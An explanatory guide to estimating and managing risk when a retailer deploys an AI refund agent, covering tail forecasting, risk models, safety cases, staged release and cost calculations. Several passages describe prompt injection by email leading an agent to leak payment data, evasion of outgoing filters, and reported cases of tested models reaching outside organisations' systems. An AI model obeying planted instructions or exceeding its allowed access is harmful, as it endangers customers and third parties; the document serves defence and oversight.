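Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that a few million failure-free miles would be enough to check their rates. The retailer can measure small overpayments long before it sees a severe error. But a low rate of overpayments doesn't guarantee a low rate of leaks, because the causes may be different. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't establish safety and that developers need other methods. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure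 the safety of these cars accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Tests with no failures are weak evidence partly because they record only whether each run failed. An email with a 1% chance of making the agent leak data counts the same as one with no chance, if neither causes a leak. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this chance for each prompt, called its elicitation probability, and uses the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a large deployment.

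The method has four steps:

1. Run each test prompt many times and record the share of runs, p, that produce the unwanted behaviour. Someone with access to the model's internal probabilities can sometimes read p off directly.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
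4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in 100,000 would reach, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. The following invented example uses 1,000 test emails and, for simplicity, two points instead of ten.

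| Number of emails | Chance that the most dangerous one causes a severe error | −log₁₀ of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% | 4 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% | 3 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% | 2.25 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% | 1.69 |

The values in the last column fall by a quarter at each step. The retailer would receive 100,000 emails in ten months, and the worst of these emails would cause a severe error about 2% of the time. A dishonest customer who found that email's wording and sent it 50 times would have a nearly two-in-three chance of causing at least one severe error.

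Evaluators can also add up the forecasts over all requests. If each of 10,000 emails a month has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a severe error, the chance of at least one error is about 10% in the first month and 70% in the first year. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that a harmful output could become likely overall even though no single prompt was likely to produce it.

The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used samples of at most 1,000 to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast the risk from the single most dangerous prompt, across a range of sample sizes, 72% of the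 forecasts were that close. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

A forecast that is right to within a factor of ten is useful when the only alternative is a test that found no failures. The retailer could use the forecast to learn that a failure it has never seen will probably occur within the year, but not to determine whether the agent will make two severe errors a year or ten.

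The method also assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, and this is the assumption most likely to fail for refunds. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt their wording to the model, or users who find new uses for it. Because the line is fitted to ten prompts, a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test, using Anthropic models from 2024.

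Cost is another difficulty. The retailer can't see the model's internal probabilities, so it would have to run each email repeatedly. Running 1,000 emails 100 times each would cost $11,000 at $0.11 per run. The retailer could reduce this cost by dropping emails that look harmless after the first few runs, since only the ten most dangerous emails affect the forecast.

### Splitting a harm into steps

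A harm that is too rare to test as a whole may consist of steps that are common enough to test separately. Engineers have estimated the risk of nuclear accidents this way for decades. They list the events that would have to happen in sequence, estimate the probability of each one given the events before it, and multiply these probabilities.

In the method proposed in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), an assessor starts with an AI system's knowledge, capabilities and access, and asks what harm could follow. The assessor also works backward from a harm to what would have to go wrong first. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions among those that an AI system consults. The system stores the document, reads it later while answering an ordinary question, and forwards private data to the attacker.

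The retailer could face a similar attack by email. The table splits one route to the leak into three steps, with invented figures. Each range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Step | Best estimate | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a given month, someone emails a hidden instruction to send out payment details | 10% | 3.3% to 30% | Security staff's judgement |
| The agent obeys it | 5% | 2.5% to 10% | Tests |
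| The filter on outgoing messages misses the data | 20% | 6.7% to 60% | Filter supplier's figures |
| All three happen | 0.1% | 0.018% to 0.55% | Calculation |

For the second step, the retailer could hide such instructions in 400 test emails, using invented customers and a fake outbox so that the test can't cause a real leak. If the agent obeys 20 of them, the estimate is 5%. Chance alone makes the range about 3% to 7%, and the retailer widens it because real attackers may write more or less effective instructions than its testers did.

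Multiplying the best estimates gives 1 in 1,000 a month. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 18,000 and the high ends 1 in 56, but the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Analysts usually handle this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each step from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors in the three estimates are unrelated, 90% of the results fall between about 1 in 5,500 and 1 in 180.

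The average of the simulated results is about 1.7 in 1,000, which is higher than the best estimate because the high values raise it. The expected harm is therefore about $5,100 a month, rather than the $3,000 an assessment would get by multiplying only the best estimates.

The simulation also shows which further evidence would most narrow the estimate. The final range extends a factor of 5.5 in either direction. Knowing exactly how often the agent obeys would reduce that factor only to 4.7, while knowing exactly how often the filter fails would reduce it to 3.7. The retailer should therefore spend its next day of testing on the filter, even though the agent is the new and worrying part of the system.

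Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. An attacker clever enough to fool the agent may also know how to get data past a filter, for example by spelling out digits as words. If the filter misses 60% of the leaks that such an attacker causes, the risk triples.

### A quantitative model of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. The paper first estimates these figures for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimates how much each would rise if attackers had a model with a given score on two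 hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

Nobody has data for the second part, so the researchers relied on judgement. For one kind of attack, they ran a version of a Delphi study, in which nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and more as the benchmark tasks got harder. To produce more estimates, the researchers also used language models as simulated experts. The models' estimates were similar to the humans' for probabilities but often much lower for quantities, and they expressed more certainty.

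In seven of the nine models, AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. This seems right, especially for estimates from language models, because the only comparison with humans showed large disagreements about quantities.

### From a model's knowledge to a person's ability

A model like this has to estimate from a benchmark score what a person can do with the AI system. Biology provides the best test of that step. Leading language models outperform experts on written tests about laboratory work, which has raised concern that these models could help beginners make dangerous viruses.

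*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks stood in for the process of building a virus from its published genetic sequence, but used only safe substitutes. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models with their safety classifiers turned off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had no instructor or written procedure, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

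Four participants with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Finding no significant difference in this trial therefore doesn't rule out a large effect, much as seeing no failures in too few test runs doesn't rule out rare ones.

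The other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People who used them did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without them. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural stages the researchers tracked. An analysis pooling all five tasks estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

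The transcripts and surveys help explain why high test scores didn't lead to much success. Models often produced wrong genetic sequences for one of the tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Four in ten participants never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

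This is good evidence that a benchmark score can greatly overstate what beginners will achieve, and it weakens any risk model that treats the two as equivalent. It is poor evidence about present danger, because the participants used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. But the trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could make real attempts harder.

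The retailer could run a much simpler trial of the same kind. It could offer people a small prize for getting a false refund out of a test copy of the agent, and let half of them use a chatbot to write their emails. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%, it would need about 200 people in each group, which is more than Hong and colleagues had.

### Whether the numbers inform or mislead

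People who favour risk models argue that they are better than the rules AI developers mostly use, which take the form "if the model passes this test, add these safeguards". Murray and colleagues object that these rules don't include a measurement of the risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. They also argue that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Two managers who both call a leak "unlikely" may not realise that one means 1 in 50 and the other 1 in 50,000 until they write the numbers down.

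The argument against this approach is that many of these numbers are guesses, and multiplying them makes them look like measurements. In a power plant, an engineer can look up how often a particular valve fails. A language model has no comparable parts, it changes with each new version, and it may fail in ways that nobody put in the diagram. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They ask for broad bands, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000", and require assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind each one. This avoids false precision, but an assessor can still choose the wrong band.

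Expert judgement can be badly wrong even about a planned experiment. Before the biology trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language model group would complete the core tasks. The forecast for the language model group was about five times too high, an error too large to attribute to chance. A risk model based on that forecast would have overstated the danger from these participants by the same factor. The experts were predicting a well-defined event with a result due in a few months, whereas someone estimating how many attackers will target a retailer next year has no such event or result to work with.

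Asking for cautious estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the caution compounds across steps. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors who disagree discuss their reasons and then settle on the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid understating the risk. If the retailer did this at all three steps of the leak, its overall estimate would be 1 in 56, which is 18 times its best estimate and far outside the simulated range. Caution is easier to understand and debate when it is applied once, to the final result.

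How much the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Suppose the retailer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak each month. The simulated range, from 1 in 5,500 to 1 in 180, is entirely above that limit, so the retailer can reject the design without a more precise estimate. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, the model couldn't show whether the design met it, and quoting the best estimate would be misleading.

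If the retailer hides full payment details from the agent, a leak by this route also requires a mistake in the permissions. The retailer puts the chance of such a mistake at 1%, with a range from 0.33% to 3%. The best estimate for a leak then falls to 1 in 100,000, and the whole range, from about 1 in 760,000 to 1 in 13,000, is below the limit. The 1% is also a guess, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the decision.

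A more serious weakness is that the calculation covers only one route to a leak. The agent might attach the wrong customer's file to a reply even with no attacker involved, or a member of staff might paste customer records into its instructions. The total risk is roughly the sum over all routes, including those nobody has thought of, and narrowing the range for one route leaves the others as uncertain as before. The figure is therefore better for comparing two designs than for telling customers how safe their data is.

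### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides that claim into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. Some of the evidence may be numerical, but the argument doesn't have to end in a single probability.

The retailer's main claim might be that the agent can't expose customers' full payment details. It could support this with four smaller claims:

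- The order database shows the agent only the last four digits of a card. The evidence is the permission settings and a test that tries to look up full numbers.
- None of the agent's other tools gives access to full numbers. The evidence is a complete list of the tools and a day of attempts by someone who wasn't involved in building the system.
- Customers' own emails don't contain card numbers when the agent reads them. The evidence is a test of the software that removes them.
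- Nobody can change the permissions or add a tool without a new assessment. The evidence is the settings that control who can make changes.

None of these claims requires the retailer to estimate how many attackers there are or how persuasive they will be, which is the main attraction of a safety case for severe harms. An agent that never receives a card number can't reveal one whatever an email says, while an agent that passes a test of 3,000 emails might still reveal one in response to a better-written email. Critics can also see exactly which claims to challenge. For example, someone who finds card numbers in the photographs that customers attach has found a counterexample to the third claim.

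Wisakanto and colleagues object that people who have to build a convincing argument are tempted to define the setting too narrowly. The retailer's case would look complete if it covered email but left out the telephone transcripts that the agent also reads. They also object that one false claim can invalidate the whole argument. If the vendor adds a tool that searches old files, and some of those files contain card numbers, the argument fails even if the other three claims are still true.

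A safety case still requires judging probabilities. If each of the four claims has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, there is only an 81% chance that all of them are. An argument that seems convincing at every step can therefore leave considerable doubt about its conclusion. A second safeguard that works even if the first argument fails, such as the filter on outgoing messages, usually adds more assurance than further evidence for a claim that is already well supported.

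The argument about severe financial losses can be shorter because daily payments are limited to $15,000. Testers can try to get past the limit or make the agent change it, and the accountant can confirm that the retailer can afford to lose that much in a day.

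## Using pilots and staged release to gather evidence

Once the retailer has limited how much the agent can lose in a day, it can try the agent on real requests and observe the results. In a staged release, an organisation widens a system's users, tasks or permissions in steps, with a test to pass at each one. The usual order is to run the system silently, let it make suggestions, let it act on a small share of cases, and then let it act widely. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends much the same order, with offline tests and simulations first. Each stage replaces some predictions with observations, but also exposes more people to mistakes.

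### Running silently beside staff

In silent running, or shadow mode, the agent reads live requests and records what it would do, while staff handle the same requests without seeing its answers. It can look up orders but can't pay anyone or send an email.

Shadow mode is like a replay, except that nobody has to reconstruct old records. If the warehouse is two days behind, the agent sees the same out-of-date database as the staff. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which advises smaller companies on using agents, lists problems that shadow mode exposes, including missing data, fragile connections between systems, and corrections that employees make without anyone noticing.

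*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one hospital's test of a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. On old images held back from training, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of ranking a random kidney that needed surgery above a random one that didn't. When the team ran it silently on new patients in 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney.

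The new patients were younger, so the team first adjusted the model for age and for which kidney was affected. This raised the score only to 0.51. The main problem was that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting them raised the score to 0.85, and a retrained model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial with new patients. The size of this drop does not indicate how a refund agent will do, but more testing on the old images would not have revealed the fault. Smaller drops may be more typical. *DEPLOYR* reports that 12 models for predicting laboratory results generally scored several points lower in silent running than on past data.

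Silent running can't show how people respond to the system. In the chest X-ray evaluation in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists couldn't see the AI's output. This protected patients from any tendency radiologists might have to trust it too much, but it also meant the evaluation couldn't measure that tendency. Similarly, the retailer won't learn how customers would have answered the agent's questions, because the agent never sends them.

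Customers get the same service as before, but the vendor's software now reads their messages, so the main new risk is to their privacy. The retailer also has to pay someone to settle disagreements, because if the agent and the staff differ on 8% of requests, the staff may be wrong on some of them.

### Suggesting with approval

Next, staff see the agent's drafts and decide whether to use them. The retailer can now measure how much time the drafts save on live work, which drafts staff reject, and how many planted errors staff catch.

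*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that maintain computer services, recommends defining each supervised action by its preconditions, a preview, an approval, a check afterwards and a way to reverse it. For a refund, the precondition might be that the parcel has arrived. The preview shows the amount and the order, and the check confirms that exactly one payment went out.

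Approval also takes staff time. Reviewing 10,000 drafts a month at one minute each takes 167 hours. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) warns that a policy that sends people too many low-risk cases may lead them to bypass the review or approve mechanically. It recommends tracking the reviewers' workload, the waiting time and the share of reviews that prove unnecessary. If these get worse during the pilot, the retailer has learned that it can't rely on approval for its full volume of requests.

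The retailer still doesn't know how well the agent would do alone, because staff correct some of its mistakes and accept others. To help identify the mistakes staff accept, a second person could decide 100 of the requests without seeing the agent's drafts. Some customers are also now exposed to the errors that staff miss.

The retailer can remove approval in stages. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two intermediate arrangements. A person can review the results before they become final, or the agent can work alone until a risk signal, such as a sensitive or irreversible action, makes it stop and ask. Holding payments until someone checks the list at 5 p.m. is an example of the first.

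### Acting on a small share of requests

Software engineers call this stage a canary release. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* advises starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Routine refunds, for example, are frequent, can be reversed if payments are held until evening, and can be checked against order records by a program.

The retailer could give the agent a random 10% of its 7,000 routine monthly requests and leave the rest with staff. It could then compare how many customers in each group write back, reword a refused claim or shop there again.

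A small pilot reveals little about rare harms. If none of the 700 pilot requests ends in a severe error, then by the rule of three there could still be up to 30 severe errors a month once the agent handles all 7,000. Dishonest customers also have less reason to study an agent that handles only one request in ten.

The 700 customers bear the risk, and they probably didn't volunteer. Their ordinary refunds would total about $700 a day, so the retailer can lower the daily refund limit from $15,000 to $1,000. The limit doesn't help customers whom the agent refuses, so they need a quick way to reach a person.

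### Acting widely

The retailer can see the effects of scale only once the agent handles all routine requests. Customers may share wordings that work, and the exceptions that the agent passes on may overwhelm the one supervisor who can approve them. If the agent handled 84,000 requests in a year without a severe error, the upper bound on the rate of such errors would be about 1 in 28,000, which is still far too high to rule out a leak of payment details.

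Mistakes also spread faster. A fault that appears on Friday evening could affect nearly 600 requests by Monday morning. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* therefore recommends returning the agent to shadow mode if unsupported actions become more common or the monitoring changes, until it has passed a replay and a limited release again. Monitoring can still miss mistakes, because a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may shop elsewhere and the organisation may never learn of the error. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* points out that correct answers may arrive late or never, so an organisation has to estimate the risk that a system is breaking its limits.

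### Setting a gate between stages

A gate is a rule, fixed before the data come in, for deciding whether a system moves to the next stage. Without a fixed rule, a manager who wants the agent to succeed can argue that a result of 4% is close enough to a limit of 3%. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) uses three outcomes: promote the new version, hold it, or roll back to the old one.

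Suppose the retailer considers an error rate of 3% unacceptable and hopes for 1%. It decides to check 500 of the agent's decisions and promote the agent if at most 8 are wrong. An agent with a true error rate of 3% would make about 15 errors and pass only 3.5% of the time. An agent with a rate of 1% would pass 93% of the time. The pilot takes about three weeks, plus two more to allow time for customer complaints.

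Under the stopping rule, the retailer can end the test early at the ninth error, because the agent has already failed. Stopping then never causes a false pass. The retailer should also stop immediately if the agent exposes anyone's data, however low its error rate. Lonkar (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that a high score elsewhere can't offset failing a mandatory requirement.

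Stopping early to pass the agent is different. Suppose a manager checks the results after every 100 decisions and promotes the agent as soon as they look good enough. At each check, the manager sets the highest error limit that keeps the chance of passing an agent with a 3% error rate below 5%.

| Decisions so far | Errors allowed | Chance that a 3% agent meets this limit | Chance that it has passed by now |
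|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 200 | 1 | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| 400 | 6 | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| 500 | 8 | 3.5% | 9.8% |

Each look is strict enough by itself, but five looks give the bad agent five chances to pass by luck, which raises its chance of passing from 3.5% to 9.8%. More looks raise it further. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey experiments in which nothing had any effect and ran a standard 5% test after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. The test gave a false positive in about 35% of the simulations. According to *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016), the figure approaches 100% with unlimited looks. Retaking the test has the same effect, since an agent with a 3.5% chance of passing a single attempt has a 10% chance of passing at least one of three.

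The retailer can check the results early if it plans the check in advance. It could, for example, promote the agent after 300 decisions if at most 2 are wrong, and otherwise continue to 500. This adds at most 0.6 percentage points to the chance of a false pass, and an agent with a 1% error rate would finish early 42% of the time. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) describes a form of test that people can stop at any time without raising the test's error rate above its limit.

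Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, tried stopping limits fixed in advance on about 2,000 online experiments at Meta. The average experiment ended after 8 days instead of 14, with error rates consistent with the targets. They also give several warnings that apply to refunds:

- Carrying on after a signal to give up creates further chances of a false pass.
- The same people often come back, so more days add less information than they seem to. If one claimant sent 50 of the 500 requests, the retailer has far fewer than 500 independent observations.
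- A test that ends early because of good results tends to overstate them, so the retailer shouldn't use the error rate from an early pass as its forecast.

### When earlier evidence stops counting

Passing a gate is evidence about one version of the agent, with the permissions and customers it had at the time. If the retailer then raises the payment limit from $50 to $500, the earlier 500 decisions include no payments above $50, and the higher limit may attract new false claims. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* bases promotion on the authority the agent has already exercised rather than on its model's capabilities.

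New users cause a similar problem. If the pilot covered only customers with accounts, the retailer knows little about guests who paid with gift cards. It could reweight the results to account for guests only if the pilot had included some.

A new model version can change everything at once. Lonkar proposes freezing each version before testing it and testing every changed version on fresh cases, because a pass on the old cases may show only that the vendor fixed the known errors. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, proposes a similar rule for software that trains robots. When a component changes, the software marks its measured success rate as out of date and keeps the old figure only for reference. Neither proposal has been tested much. Lonkar ran only a statistical simulation, and Yu's rule had not yet been used in a real run.

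Small declines can also add up. If the retailer accepts any update that is at most half a point less accurate than the last, six updates could lower accuracy by 3 points without failing a gate. Lonkar addresses this by comparing each new version with a fixed reference version as well as with the one it replaces.

When the system changes, a reasonable compromise is to repeat only the steps that the change affects. Restarting the whole process every time would be too strict, because a vendor that updates its model every month would never get past the pilot. For a new model version, the retailer could repeat the replay, a week of silent running and a limited release. For a higher payment limit, it could require approval only for payments above the old limit. The retailer also needs a contract that forbids the vendor from changing the model without notice.

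### The Singapore principle of validated deployment

In May 2026, researchers, companies and government bodies met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their consensus report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. Under one of these, validated deployment, an agent's tests and release criteria should match its autonomy, the sensitivity of its work and the range of things it can do. An organisation should have clear criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing the agent.

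Under this principle, three groups share the work. Developers build the test environments and grading methods. Deployers, such as the retailer, decide how much autonomy to allow and when to expand or restrict it. Outside evaluators independently check whether the agent meets the criteria under realistic conditions. The companion report treats approval as something to reassess while the agent operates. For example, it cites Amazon's cloud business, which recommends starting with mandatory human oversight and automatically reducing a system's autonomy when a security event occurs.

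This supports staged release, but it doesn't establish whether the retailer should check 500 decisions or 5,000. According to the companion report, testing and deployment have fewer established practices than other parts of managing agents. The retailer has to set its own numbers and write down the conditions for returning to an earlier stage as well as for advancing to the next. For example, the agent might return to drafting whenever it reaches its daily payment limit.

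### What to record from the first day

If the agent makes 12 known errors in 400 requests in April and 30 in 2,000 requests in May, its error rate has fallen from 3% to 1.5%, even though the number of errors has risen.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (September 2026) explains this problem using driverless cars. US regulators collect crash reports, but these don't include how far each company's cars drove, and several reports may describe the same crash. The reports are useful for spotting incidents but can't show which company's cars are safer. A study of Waymo's cars could compare them with human drivers because it had the distance driven, 7.14 million miles, but the comparison still depended on matching the human drivers to the same places and conditions.

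The paper concludes that developers should decide what they may later want to claim about a system and start collecting the necessary data before deployment, because some of it may not be recoverable afterwards. It is a position paper based on one industry, but its argument is hard to dispute. Years later, the retailer can still reconstruct its payments from bank statements, but without logs it can't determine how many requests the agent refused or whether the order database was down at the time.

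For every request, the retailer should therefore record:

- whether the agent handled it, drafted a reply or passed it to staff
- the model version, instructions, tools and payment limit in force
- any faults in the database or other tools
- what the reviewer changed, and how long the review took
- the final outcome, including complaints and errors that came to light later

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends also recording each step the agent takes, because many failures don't show in the final answer. It advises keeping these records at least until the rollout ends. The records contain customers' personal details, so the retailer has to protect them too. If the vendor stores them, the contract should guarantee the retailer its own copy.

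### When the test itself does harm

The more realistic a test is, the more harm it can do. A system piloted with real customers can refuse them money they are owed, and an agent tested with real tools can affect people who have no connection with the test.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately disclosed that models undergoing security tests had gained access to outside organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models did so at three organisations. According to Fortune (2026), the company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Harm to outsiders was therefore rare per run, but developers run enough tests that rare events still happen.

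Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, explains why tests can be riskier than ordinary use. Evaluators don't yet know what the system can do, and they may deliberately relax some safeguards to see how it behaves without them. An agent that fails at first may also keep trying other routes to its goal. Lu recommends relaxing safeguards only inside a contained area, while an outer boundary that the agent can't change stays in force. She proposes four further measures:

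- Several supervisors, human or AI, assess risky actions before the agent takes them. They should use different methods or evidence, though they may still share a blind spot.
- An independent verifier checks that the safeguards work, instead of assuming that they do.
- A monitor records the agent's behaviour without giving it any feedback, so that the agent has less reason to act differently.
- A coordinated shutdown stops everything the agent has started, including scheduled tasks and work it has passed to other agents.

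Each measure takes time or computing power, and Lu reports no experiment showing how well they work together. She also points out that a shutdown may not undo effects outside the boundary, which makes the boundary the most important part.

The retailer's tests are much less dangerous, but the retailer can use the same approach. When testers try to trick the agent, they should use invented customers and simulated tools, and block emails to real addresses. Shutting down the live pilot should stop the agent and cancel the payments waiting for the evening check. The retailer should rehearse the shutdown before the first real request, because rolling back to the old software won't recover a payment that has already left the bank.

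## Deciding whether, where and with how much autonomy to deploy

Before customers use the agent, the retailer has to decide which requests it may handle and whether staff must approve its decisions. The retailer based its first table of net benefits on guesses made before testing. It now has the vendor's results, but these are ranges, so it has to calculate the monthly net benefit at both ends of each range.

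### The retailer's calculation

Reweighting the vendor's test gave a success rate of 78.25% to 88.25% over all requests, and 3,000 runs without a severe error still allow up to 10 severe errors a month. The retailer adds some invented values:

- Each correct decision saves $4.
- Each ordinary error that takes effect costs $15.
- Each severe error that takes effect, such as sending a customer's bank details to a stranger, costs another $5,000.
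- Review costs $1.50 per request, or three minutes of staff time, and catches 80% of errors of both kinds.

When staff catch an error, they handle the request as they would have without the agent, so the retailer saves nothing and loses only the cost of the review. For N requests with success rate s, m severe errors and catch rate d:

net benefit = 4Ns − 15N(1 − s)(1 − d) − 5,000m(1 − d) − 1.50N

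Without review, d is zero and the last term disappears.

The retailer also considers giving the agent only the simple requests, which are half of the total. The agent got 96% of these right in the test. The vendor's 2,100 simple runs included no severe errors, so the upper bound on the rate of severe errors is 3/2,100, or about 7.1 a month in 5,000 requests. Review would reduce this bound to 1.43 a month.

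| Deployment | Savings | Ordinary errors | Severe errors | Review | Net a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, unattended: low | 7,825 × $4 = $31,300 | 2,175 × $15 = $32,625 | 10 × $5,000 = $50,000 | $0 | −$51,325 |
| All requests, unattended: high | 8,825 × $4 = $35,300 | 1,175 × $15 = $17,625 | $0 | $0 | +$17,675 |
| All requests, reviewed: low | $31,300 | 435 × $15 = $6,525 | 2 × $5,000 = $10,000 | $15,000 | −$225 |
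| All requests, reviewed: high | $35,300 | 235 × $15 = $3,525 | $0 | $15,000 | +$16,775 |
| Simple requests, reviewed: low | 4,800 × $4 = $19,200 | 40 × $15 = $600 | 1.43 × $5,000 = $7,143 | $7,500 | +$3,957 |
| Simple requests, reviewed: high | $19,200 | $600 | $0 | $7,500 | +$11,100 |

Only the narrow, reviewed deployment makes money at both the low and high ends of the range. The low results for all requests are also too favourable, because the vendor's test left out a tenth of those requests, and its clean result gives no evidence about severe errors among them.

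The narrow deployment's low result stays positive under somewhat worse assumptions. If the warehouse's two-day delay lowers the agent's success on simple requests to 90%, the low result is +$1,857. It reaches zero only when success falls to about 85%. If reviewers send back 10% of the correct decisions for staff to redo, the low result is +$2,037.

It is more sensitive to sorting mistakes. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 requests that the retailer treats as simple are really disputes. The agent would still get 92.4% of the requests right. But the vendor tested the agent on only 300 disputes, so the bound on severe errors among them is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 700, and the low result falls to −$1,589. The retailer should therefore test whatever sorts the requests as carefully as it tests the agent.

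### How the result depends on reviewers and severe errors

The catch rate and the cost of a severe error are the least reliable numbers in the calculation. The next table shows how the low result for simple, reviewed requests changes as these two numbers vary.

| Share of errors caught | Severe error costs $2,500 | Severe error costs $5,000 | Severe error costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +$1,271 | −$7,657 | −$25,514 |
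| 70% | +$5,443 | +$86 | −$10,629 |
| 80% | +$7,529 | +$3,957 | −$3,186 |
| 90% | +$9,614 | +$7,829 | +$4,257 |

At $5,000 per severe error, staff have to catch about 70% of errors for the low result to stay positive. If they catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 72% and 88%, and the bottom of that range is just high enough. At a catch rate of 80%, the low result turns negative once a severe error costs more than about $7,800.

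Severe errors matter far more here than ordinary ones. If staff missed every ordinary error but still caught 80% of the severe ones, the low result would be +$1,557. Reviewers should therefore spend their three minutes checking who will receive a message and what it contains before checking whether a $36 refund should have been $30. The retailer should also plant some severe errors in its checks, since staff who notice wrong amounts may not notice a wrong attachment.

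Better reviewers would also change which deployment looks best. At a catch rate of 90%, the low result for reviewing all requests is +$8,038, slightly above the narrow deployment's +$7,829. The main argument against handling all requests is then that some of them are untested.

### Expected value, worst cases and fixed limits

The retailer could choose the deployment with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible results, weighted by probability. This requires a best estimate of the severe-error rate as well as a bound. Laplace's rule of succession, a convention, estimates the rate as 1/(n + 2) after n runs without a severe error. That gives about 3.3 severe errors a month for all requests and 2.4 for simple ones. The table uses these figures and the midpoint of the success range.

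| Option | Low | High | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| All requests, unattended | −$51,325 | +$17,675 | −$8,500 |
| All requests, reviewed | −$225 | +$16,775 | +$9,900 |
| Simple requests, unattended | −$19,514 | +$16,200 | +$4,300 |
| Simple requests, reviewed | +$3,957 | +$11,100 | +$8,700 |

Reviewing all requests has the highest expected value, but this ranking depends on using Laplace's convention to estimate how often severe errors occur. If the retailer instead expects one severe error every two months across all requests, and half as many across simple ones, letting the agent handle simple requests unattended has the highest expected value, at about $15,000. The test results are consistent with both estimates.

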